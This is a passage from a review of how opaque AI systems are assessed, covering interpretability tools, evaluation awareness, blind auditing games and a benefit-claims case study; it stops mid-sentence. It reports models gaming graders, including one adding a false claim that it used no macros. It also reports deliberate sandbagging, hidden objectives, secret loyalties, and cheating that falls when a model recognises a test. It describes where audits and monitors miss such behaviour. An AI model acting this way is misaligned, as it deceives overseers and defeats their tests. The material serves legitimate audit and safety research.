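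The descriptions are most useful for suggesting what to investigate, including problems no one would have thought to train a probe for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions showed that it had represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it switched languages, and before the message contained any obvious clue. This led researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found English translations of foreign-language messages paired with replies in the original language.

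Researchers can test whether a description of a model's activations matters by editing it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. This success rate is high enough to show that the description captured something real, but not to treat any single description as established.

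Some of the descriptions are false. Given a text about Korean history, an autoencoder named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's beliefs that way. The model that writes the descriptions may also add its own inferences to what the activations contain.

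Interpretability tools can also miss problems in other ways. A model with a planted back door might be unable to describe its trigger, even though a simpler tool could detect it. The choice of layer matters too, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer of one test model missed a hidden motive that an earlier layer revealed. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* adds that if developers rewarded models for harmless-looking descriptions, the models might learn to satisfy the reader, and the method would lose its value for audits. Developers should therefore keep these tools out of training.

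The computation required limits how much text anyone can examine. Training on a model with 27 billion weights took 16 high-end processors a day and a half, after an initial training stage. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, which agents often produce. An operator could run a probe that needs little computation on all the text and generate descriptions only for the passages it flags.

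### Explanations that the explainer can choose

A bank that has to explain a refusal will probably use a method that treats the model as a black box and explains one decision afterwards, rather than any of these tools. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, estimate how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the score. Other methods look for a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income.

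*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that such explanations are unsuitable when the parties' interests conflict. An engineer explaining a model to a colleague wants to find its faults, whereas a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant wants an explanation she can't contest. The methods leave many choices to whoever runs them, so the bank can pick the explanation that suits it, and the applicant has no way to notice.

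Even a very simple model gives the bank this freedom. Suppose a score rises by one point for every €100 of monthly income and falls by one point for every €100 of monthly repayments. An applicant earns €2,500 and repays €1,000. The contribution of each fact depends on whom the bank compares her with:

| Comparison group | Average income | Average repayments | Effect of her income | Effect of her repayments |
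|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | €4,000 | €900 | −15 points | −1 point |
| Applicants from her district | €2,500 | €400 | 0 points | −6 points |

The bank can truthfully say that her income was the main reason for her low score, or that it had no effect. With a complex network, the bank has many more explanations to choose from. Testing the explanations doesn't help much, according to Bordt and colleagues. At best, an examiner can check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly.

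Manipulated explanations are a serious problem for laws that give people a right to an explanation, such as Article 86 of the EU AI Act. They are less of a problem in medicine, where the software company and the doctor both want a correct diagnosis. Interpretability tools are harder to manipulate, because researchers can intervene on the model to check a finding. But a vendor can still choose which layer to examine and which findings to publish, so an assessor should ask for the full list of checks the vendor ran.

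### Internal inspection in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on white-box analyses. To monitor training, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to select transcripts at the 99th percentile of suspicious internal activity. This is a sensible way to decide what to read first, but it can't measure how common a problem is, because a percentile cutoff always selects about 1% of transcripts, even if all of them are harmless.

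In one of these transcripts, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the false line as a way to mislead the grader, although nothing in the visible text mentioned one. A careful reader of the program could have found the false statement, but the descriptions also provided a likely motive. That motive suggests that the model might do the same wherever it expects a grader.

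Most of the published figures concern evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model has recognised a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the descriptions indicated awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding test and in under 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6 and found internal signs of awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of them. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. When the researchers rewrote the test questions to sound more realistic, the signs of awareness fell or stayed the same.

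Figures for evaluation awareness are hard to compare across reports. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that in the behavioural audit the model showed awareness only internally in 6.5% of turns, only in its text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives about 29% of transcripts for the same model. Both could be correct because they use different units. If 6.8% of turns showed internal awareness (6.5% plus 0.3%) and turns were independent, about 30% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. An assessor comparing two models therefore has to check whether the figures count turns or conversations.

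Later models show more awareness, at least by some measures. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk. About 6% showed the model actively exploiting it. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

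cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because an assessor can't adjust a risk rating without knowing whether the model behaves better or worse when it recognises a test. The size of the effect can be measured. In peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a single added line told the model that it was in a test of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate in that environment fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one artificial environment, but if the result holds more widely, a behavioural test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

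OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less of this kind of evidence. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI measured deception by monitoring the model's chain of thought. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that year, Google DeepMind relied on tests of the model's capabilities, such as acting unnoticed. Both companies use internal activity mainly to catch problems during operation, Google DeepMind with misuse probes and OpenAI with token-by-token monitoring.

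Even at Anthropic, internal inspection has had limited influence on the overall risk rating. Anthropic's February risk report listed "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of seven kinds of evidence that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. Anthropic raised its rating in August because of incidents in its cybersecurity tests, not because of anything in its models' activations.

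### Can these tools provide assurance?

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers don't understand how their own models work. This makes it hard to rule out dangers such as deception, he wrote, since a deceptive model would hide the evidence. He hoped for something like a medical scan that could reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power before its release. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei worried that it might not advance fast enough to keep up with the growing power of models.

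Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He supports the research but doubts it can show that a powerful model is safe. The tools capture only part of a model's activity, so researchers who find no sign of deception can't tell whether it is absent or in the part they missed. More capable models may also be harder to interpret. Nanda therefore recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, alongside monitoring and behavioural tests.

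Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further that month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that large networks, like brains and weather systems, are too complex to reduce to a mechanism that a person can follow. They preferred to study broad patterns in the activations. Their criticism applies mainly to attribution graphs and similar methods that try to trace a computation step by step. It hardly affects probes, which can detect a pattern without explaining how the model produced it.

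The evidence since then supports part of Amodei's case. Internal inspection has revealed things that the models' text left out, including awareness of tests and a likely motive for a false statement. Doctors also use brain scans without a full theory of the brain, but the scans are useful partly because doctors know from thousands of confirmed cases how often they miss a tumour. Nobody has comparable figures for deception in real models, because nobody has a confirmed list of the cases the tools missed. Anthropic could therefore reach its goal of detecting "most model problems" without being able to prove it.

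A risk rating should therefore give positive and negative findings different weight. If a tool finds signs of deception and an intervention confirms them, the rating should rise, even if the model passed every behavioural test. An inspection that finds nothing should lower the rating only as far as the tool's measured error rates allow, as with a red-team campaign that finds nothing. Developers can estimate those rates by running the tool on test models with planted goals, though a goal that arises by accident may be harder to detect.

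## Testing whether more access finds more problems

If observability matters for risk assessment, assessors with more access to a model should find more of its faults. Researchers test this by building a fault into a model and asking people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. The results only partly support the hypothesis. Assessors have done better when they could see a model's training data or train the model further, but tools that read its activations have often added little to skilful questioning.

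### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model miss too much. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also can't examine a system's parts separately, so if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. And a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

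With white-box access, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the system behaves, work on any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of giving outsiders deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since both accept that some audits need more than queries. But neither compares how many faults auditors find with each kind of access.

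### Human teams

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scores models during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to discover the model's aim. The three that succeeded had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with it.

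This fits the hypothesis, but one losing team is weak evidence, and the winners had two kinds of extra access, the weights and the training data. The data may have mattered more. Anthropic later explained that interpretability tools had worked in its earlier experiments by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the training data. It then repeated the game without the data, using a model whose single hidden motive produced dozens of habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, identified the motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

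The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise, because its auditors also had to recognise harmless models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe how one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes on the activations. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. To be correct, it had to put the probability of deliberate underperformance at 90% or more for a guilty model and 50% or less for an innocent one:

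| Model | Deliberately underperforms? | Team's estimate without training access | Team's estimate with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Maple | No | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Oak | Yes | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Yew | No | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The team got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second, which is still worse than tossing a coin. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two guilty models. It suspected all three innocent models, partly because some had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

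Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but the team didn't trust them. The probes had raised false alarms on the odd habits, and the team had trouble checking their results. White-box access therefore helped little, because the team couldn't tell when its tools were right.

Training access was more useful. Cedar's scores rose sharply after it was trained on a single correct answer to a test question, which exposed its deliberate underperformance. The team ran out of time to try this on the one test where Oak underperformed, but later analysis suggests that it would have worked. Training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't deliberately underperforming, so a rise in scores doesn't prove deception. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before measuring dangerous abilities. An assessor would then get a more accurate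 measurement even without knowing whether the model had been underperforming.

Audits do better against models that make no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company openly, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but five models are too few to establish error rates. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time.

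### AuditBench

AI agents can repeat an audit thousands of times, which human teams can't. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by planting 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include withholding information from users who might harm animals and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Additional training made the models less likely to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

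| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue outside the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model has to continue as its own reply | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

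The three most successful tools in the table needed no access to the model's internals. Each used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, largely because the agent used them badly or not at all. The honesty tool did worst because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on false leads.

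White-box tools helped on some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where the developers had planted the behaviour using documents that described it and had used the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the average success rate by almost four percentage points.

One behaviour was a bias against AI regulation. When the agent chatted with one version of the biased model, it found the bias in only one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features, showed features related to AI governance, and with this clue the agent found the bias in eight runs. It did so in 15 runs when it could have the model continue text. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this, but when the model had to write the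 user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

These tools are called "black-box", but they require more access than ordinary customers often have, since many can't make a commercial model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation. An outside assessor with only a chat window should expect results closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%. The provider could close much of that gap without revealing any weights.

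In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got good results from another kind of access. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights that makes these models describe what they have learned. Attaching the extra weights to a new model requires access to that model's own weights. On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best existing white-box tool. The lead is small, and it is only about one percentage point over the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best black-box tool.

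The adapter can also reveal a model's behaviours without revealing their cause. On a copy of the model from the 2025 Anthropic game, it revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours but never the aim behind them. Without the adapter, the model disclosed only two of the behaviours.

### When looking inside helps

White-box tools can seem useful when all they do is extract something the model would have said anyway. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give false reasons, and some had no training in explanation. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others:

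| Model's explanations | Accuracy from ten decisions alone | With the model's explanations | With the best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| Untrained | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Asking a model about its decision worked at least as well as inspecting its internals when the model explained itself truthfully. When it didn't, the best white-box tool, which estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision, added about four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the output of several of the weaker tools depended mostly on which fact was being examined, regardless of whether the rule used it.

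They also derived a limit on how much a white-box tool can add:

$$0\le \text{accuracy with tool}-\text{accuracy without tool}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 I}$$

Here both accuracies are the best that any predictor could achieve. *I* is the amount of information the tool's output adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the assessor already knows from the model's past decisions and explanations. If the tool adds no information, *I* and the gain are both zero. If *I* is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), the gain is at most √0.0025, or five percentage points.

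White-box access helped most when there were few example decisions to work from. With three examples instead of ten, the best tool scored about ten points higher than the examples alone for models that gave false reasons or had not been trained to give explanations. This matters for risk assessment because assessors seldom have many examples of the faults that worry them most.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found a clearer benefit in lie detection. It rated detectors by how often they scored a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without any activations averaged 0.90. Detectors given activations from a single layer needed only 100 transcripts to reach 0.92. Full access raised the result by 0.21 for a Mistral model, whose lies were hard to detect from the text, but by only 0.08 for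 a Gemma model.

This test suits white-box access because the auditors knew they were looking for lies and had labelled examples. In AuditBench, the agent first had to work out what kind of fault to look for. Activations seem most useful for confirming a suspicion, and an assessor without one may learn more from varied questions or from the training data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) similarly reports that black-box audits failed unless auditors knew whom a model secretly favoured, whereas checking its training data exposed the problem.

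*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports audits of 163 medical models with planted biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Black-box audits succeeded more often when the bias appeared in the models' written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. White-box tools helped auditors find the racial bias, but one of them made the age bias harder to find. If models' written reasoning becomes less revealing, black-box audits may lose much of their present advantage.

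### False alarms

AuditBench has no harmless models, so it does not penalise an agent that always reports a problem. Each model has one planted behaviour, so most of an agent's ten guesses are wrong even in a successful run. A regulator who received ten guesses about every model would have to investigate them all.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) included an unaltered model in a similar test. Under two of the three prompts, a blind auditor correctly concluded only about half the time that this model had no hidden behaviour. The auditor rarely reached that conclusion under the third prompt, which forbade the model to deny having a hidden goal.

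Suppose 10 models in 100 have a hidden fault. An auditor correctly identifies the fault in six of them, but also reports faults in 45 of the 90 harmless models. The auditor has then reported faults in at least 51 models and is right about only six. An assessor who hears that a method "finds 60% of hidden faults" therefore also needs to know how many harmless models it wrongly flags.

The introspection adapter has the same difficulty. In the UK exercise, 33.0% of its answers about the two models that deliberately underperformed described this behavior, compared with 15.8% of its answers about comparable models that didn't underperform deliberately. One such answer roughly doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to conclude that it is.

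### Planted and natural faults

Researchers call models with planted faults "model organisms", by analogy with the mice that biologists study. Results from such models may not apply to faults that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a similar method to evaluate interpretability tools and acknowledges that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

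Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Researchers typically install them by training on a narrow set of examples, which can leave obvious traces in the model's activations even on unrelated topics. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used several training methods to plant the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched the versions so that each quirk appeared about equally often. How easily white-box tools found a quirk still varied greatly with the training method. Quirks mixed into a normal stage of training, as might happen by accident, were often harder to find.

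In other respects, planted faults may be harder to find. One team in the UK exercise was trying to deceive the other, but no one is trying to hide an accidental fault. The models made to underperform also did not need to plan this in writing, whereas a model that came up with the idea itself might reveal it in its chain of thought.

Some planted faults are also too weak to be a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. It required each model to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed, so an agent that finds nothing in one of the other six may have missed very little. The paper's method, a small amount of further training, revealed the behaviour in all seven.

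These problems make the absolute success rates a poor guide to how many natural faults an audit would find. Comparisons between tools on the same models are more reliable, although the ranking of tools can depend on how researchers planted the fault.

### The access outside assessors get

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues found that voluntary outside audits of leading models had mainly used black-box access, sometimes with a short document describing the model. They also note that Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. The later experiments give it some support, since good questioning often worked as well as white-box tools, but they don't support withholding training data or the ability to train the model.

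Some outside reviewers now see more of a company's reasoning. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model was unlikely to commit sabotage. Such a review can expose weak arguments, but it relies on the company's own experiments unless the reviewer can repeat them.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either because the developer's documents aren't enough to show compliance or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access through the model's API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse.

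The Commission could learn from source code how a developer trained a model, but not what the model learned. The article doesn't mention weights, training data or permission to train the model further. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" may be broad enough to include them, and the blind audits are a good reason for the Commission to ask for them. For high-risk systems, Article 74 explicitly gives national authorities access to training and testing data.

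Everyone else depends on what companies publish. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators, covering topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, though part of the fall may reflect the addition of new companies and indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

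The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Both indexes measure disclosure, so a system can score high without being safe, or low even though it was tested. They are most useful for showing an assessor which documents a supplier could reasonably provide, because its competitors already do.

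### Grey-box assessment of a supplier's model

An organisation that buys access to a model usually can't inspect the model or the supplier's training process. It can inspect its own application, including the instructions it gives the model, the documents the model retrieves, the tools it can use and the people who rely on it. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) proposes a two-stage assessment that concentrates on the application.

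The first stage is a black-box test of the model. Automated tools such as Garak and Promptfoo send it hostile or misleading prompts and record any harmful responses. The assessor rates each problem's severity by how much harm the response could do and how hard it was to provoke. Harmful advice in reply to an ordinary question counts as more severe than the same advice after an elaborate attack, because users could receive it by accident.

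The grey-box stage adds what the organisation knows about its own use of the model, which turns severity into risk. If a model easily reveals confidential text from its instructions, the risk is minor for a bank whose instructions contain only its opening hours, but major if they contain customers' records. Similarly, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests becomes serious if loan officers use the model to check their own decisions.

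Pinacho-Davidson also recommends digitally signed reports that explain the system's decisions. An auditor can later use the signatures to verify that nobody has altered the reports, but not that the explanations are accurate.

The approach makes good use of the access buyers have, but its severity scale has a weakness. A behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger is hard to provoke, so it would get a low rating, even if someone who knew how could trigger it at will. General-purpose test prompts are also unlikely to find it. A grey-box assessment can show what damage such a behaviour could do in a particular application, for example whether the model could issue a payment without approval, but not whether the supplier's model has the behaviour.

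## Choosing what to do when a system stays opaque

An organisation with an opaque system can try to make it less opaque, limit the damage it can do, measure its results, or leave it unused. Trying to reduce the opacity first makes sense, because most of the other options leave people relying on a system they still can't inspect.

### An opaque system for benefit claims

Suppose a welfare agency buys a neural network that decides 10,000 benefit claims a month and refuses 2,000 of them. The vendor keeps the network secret, the agency stores only the final decisions, and claimants get no reasons. The hazard is that the network refuses people who are entitled to the money. On NVIDIA's scale, an assessor rates this hazard as medium probability, permanent, rapid, latent and random. The table shows the score before and after two sets of safeguards:

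| Situation | Frequency | Duration + speed of onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 3 | 2 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 36 |
| Records and sampled review | 3 | 2 + 1 | 0.5 + 2 | 22.5 |
| The same, with a narrower use | 2 | 2 + 1 | 0.5 + 2 | 15 |

Every number in the multiplication is a judgement. The agency has never counted its wrongful refusals, so "medium" is a guess, and the first score of 36 would be 48 with "high" or 24 with "low". "Permanent" is debatable too. If people who appeal get their money back, the assessor might enter "intermittent", which would lower the score from 36 to 24. But back pay doesn't restore a home someone has lost in the meantime. "Random" means only that nobody has found a pattern in the errors.

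Simkin and colleagues judge each safeguard by its effect on the components of the score. This is a good practice because the agency has to explain how a safeguard works before it can claim a lower score.

### Obtaining more access or records

Getting more access is the only option that makes the agency's existing network less opaque. The agency should first ask for the training data and permission to train the model further, because in blind audits these have often exposed more than tools that read activations. It has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The vendor may still refuse, and even with full access the agency may not be able to explain the network.

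Records are easier to get. The agency can store each claim with the network's version, score and decision. It can also pick 100 refused claims at random each month and have experienced caseworkers decide them again. It should mix in some approved claims and hide the network's decisions, so that reviewers can't assume the network refused every claim they see.

If the reviewers find 8 wrongful refusals in the first 100, the true rate is probably between 3.5% and 15%, or 70 to 300 people a month. That range is wide, but the agency previously had no estimate.

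NVIDIA's table doesn't define "easily detectable". The agency might apply the term if the review can reveal a doubling of the error rate within two months. If the agency sets an alert at 14 wrongful refusals in a sample, it will catch a rise from 8% to 16% about 75% of the time in the first month and about 94% of the time within two months. False alarms would occur in about 3% of normal months. These detection rates would justify lowering detectability from 2 to 0.5, and the score from 36 to 22.5.

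A smaller fault would be much harder to see. If the network started to refuse 20 people a month with a particular rare illness, the sample would contain about one more error than usual. The agency could claim at best that this fault is "hard to detect", for a score of 27. It also needs to know how well its reviewers recognise errors. If it slips in 50 refusals it knows are wrong and they spot 45, their true success rate is probably between 78% and 97%.

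The lower score also depends on the agency acting on what it finds. At an error rate of 8%, the network wrongly refuses about 160 people a month, and the sample contains only 8 of them. The other 152 gain nothing unless the agency finds the cause and reopens similar claims.

### Using a model that people can read

The agency could also replace the network with an interpretable model, as Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objects to explaining a black box afterwards because the explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

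Rudin also denies that interpretability usually requires giving up accuracy. She argues that when many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It may use more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age, sex and prior offences were about as accurate. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version of the proposal would require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

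Later evidence mostly supports her on data that fits in a table, such as income and household size. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven common machine-learning models with seven kinds of additive model, in which a person can see how each fact changes the score. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability across 20 datasets and 68,500 runs.

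It is less certain that people make good use of a readable model. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understood models in two areas of public policy. They found that black boxes could be as explainable as interpretable models, partly because more information about a model sometimes confused people.

A readable model that is less accurate than the network can still leave fewer errors if caseworkers can correct a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose the network gets 600 claims a month wrong and the readable model gets 700 wrong. If caseworkers can correct a third of the readable model's errors because they see how it reached them, but only a tenth of the network's, then 467 errors remain with the readable model and 540 with the network. If they correct a tenth of the errors from either system, the network is better. The agency should measure the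 correction rates before it chooses.

Some claims depend on a doctor's letter, and no readable model can replace a language model for interpreting free text. The agency could have a language model extract facts from the letter, such as the date an illness began, and let a readable model decide the claim. A caseworker can check an extracted date against the letter in seconds.

### Narrowing the permitted use

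If the agency keeps the network, it can use the network only for claims that are easy to verify, such as those from single adults who have one employer and an income the tax office can confirm. Caseworkers would decide the rest. This limits the harm even if nobody ever understands the network. But the agency saves less work, and a readable model would probably do just as well on such simple claims.

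Simkin and colleagues recommend describing the conditions under which a product is supposed to work, and identifying any that affect its predictions but that nobody can measure or label. Irregular working hours might be one if the claim form doesn't ask about them. If the agency doesn't know which claimants work irregular hours, it can't test whether the network handles them correctly.

To lower the frequency from 3 to 2, the agency first has to define the grades, since NVIDIA gives them no probabilities. It might define "medium" as 1% to 10% of refusals being wrong, and "low" as 0.1% to 1%. About 300 reviewed refusals from the narrower group with no errors would then support "low". If the reviewers find one error, they need about 475 in total. At 100 reviews a month, this takes three to five months, and until then the score should stay at 22.5.

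The agency must also specify what it is counting. If the network refuses 500 people a month instead of 2,000 and is still wrong 8% of the time, wrongful refusals fall from 160 to 40. That is an improvement, but each refusal is as likely to be wrong as before, so the grade should stay at "medium". The software has to enforce the limit, or busy staff will start to send the network other claims.

### Adding human review

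*Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) describes three levels of human oversight, taken from an EU expert group. With a human "in the loop", an officer would check every refusal before it took effect. A human "on the loop" monitors the system while it runs, as in the monthly sample. A human "in command" decides whether, when and how to use the system, and can override it.

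Checking every refusal can stop a mistake before it reaches the claimant, which sampling usually can't. Checking 2,000 refusals a month at 20 minutes each takes about 670 hours, or roughly five full-time officers. The larger problem is that an officer who can't see why the network refused a claim must either decide it again from the beginning or trust the network.

The monthly sample can show which of these the officers are doing. If 8% of the network's refusals in the sample are wrong, careful officers should overturn about 8%. If they overturn 1%, they are missing at least seven errors in eight, and their approval should not lower the score. Effective review should lower the frequency of wrongful refusals, but it should lower the detectability value only if somebody also collects the officers' corrections and looks for patterns in them.

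### Running a field trial

Even if the network stays opaque, a trial can show whether it does better than the caseworkers it would replace. Alex London's argument that reliability can matter more than explanation depends on this kind of evidence. The agency could assign claims at random to the network or to caseworkers, and have an independent panel investigate every refusal in both groups. No refusal should take effect until the panel has confirmed it. The panel should also check a sample of approvals, because if it checked only refusals, a network that approved every claim would appear to make no mistakes.

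If 8% of caseworkers' refusals are wrong and 5% of the network's are, the trial needs about 1,050 refusals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agency could collect those within two months. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the trial would need about 47,000 in each group. Trials, like other tests, are therefore poor at measuring rare errors. The result also applies only to the version tested, so the contract should forbid updates during the trial and require new tests after any later update.

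### Leaving the system unused

For systems in the EU's "unacceptable" risk category, Corrêa and Mönig require only termination. They classify systems largely by use, and one of their examples of unacceptable risk is forecasting whether people will reoffend. That standard would also require terminating Rudin's three rules, even though they are easy to read.

The case against using an opaque system is strongest when its mistakes are serious and irreversible and the operator cannot count them. The benefits agency would be in that position if it had no caseworkers to review refusals and no power to reopen them. But if 12% of caseworkers' refusals are wrong, compared with 8% of the network's, replacing the network with caseworkers would mean 80 more wrongful refusals for every 2,000 issued.

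The agency could also let the network approve claims but never refuse them. Wrongful approvals would cost public money, but nobody would lose a benefit because of the network alone. Caseworkers should not be able to tell which claims the network did not approve, or they may be inclined to refuse them.

### Estimating risk that nobody has observed

Some researchers want software to make this choice one action at a time. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose that an AI agent may take an action *x* only if

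$$S(x)\ge\hat B(x)+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat B(x)=U(x)+SB(x)+RG(x)$$

*S* is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, which they measure mainly by how well the action fits its normal behaviour. *B̂* is an estimated upper bound on the risk that nobody can observe directly, and *ε* is a safety margin. The bound has three parts:

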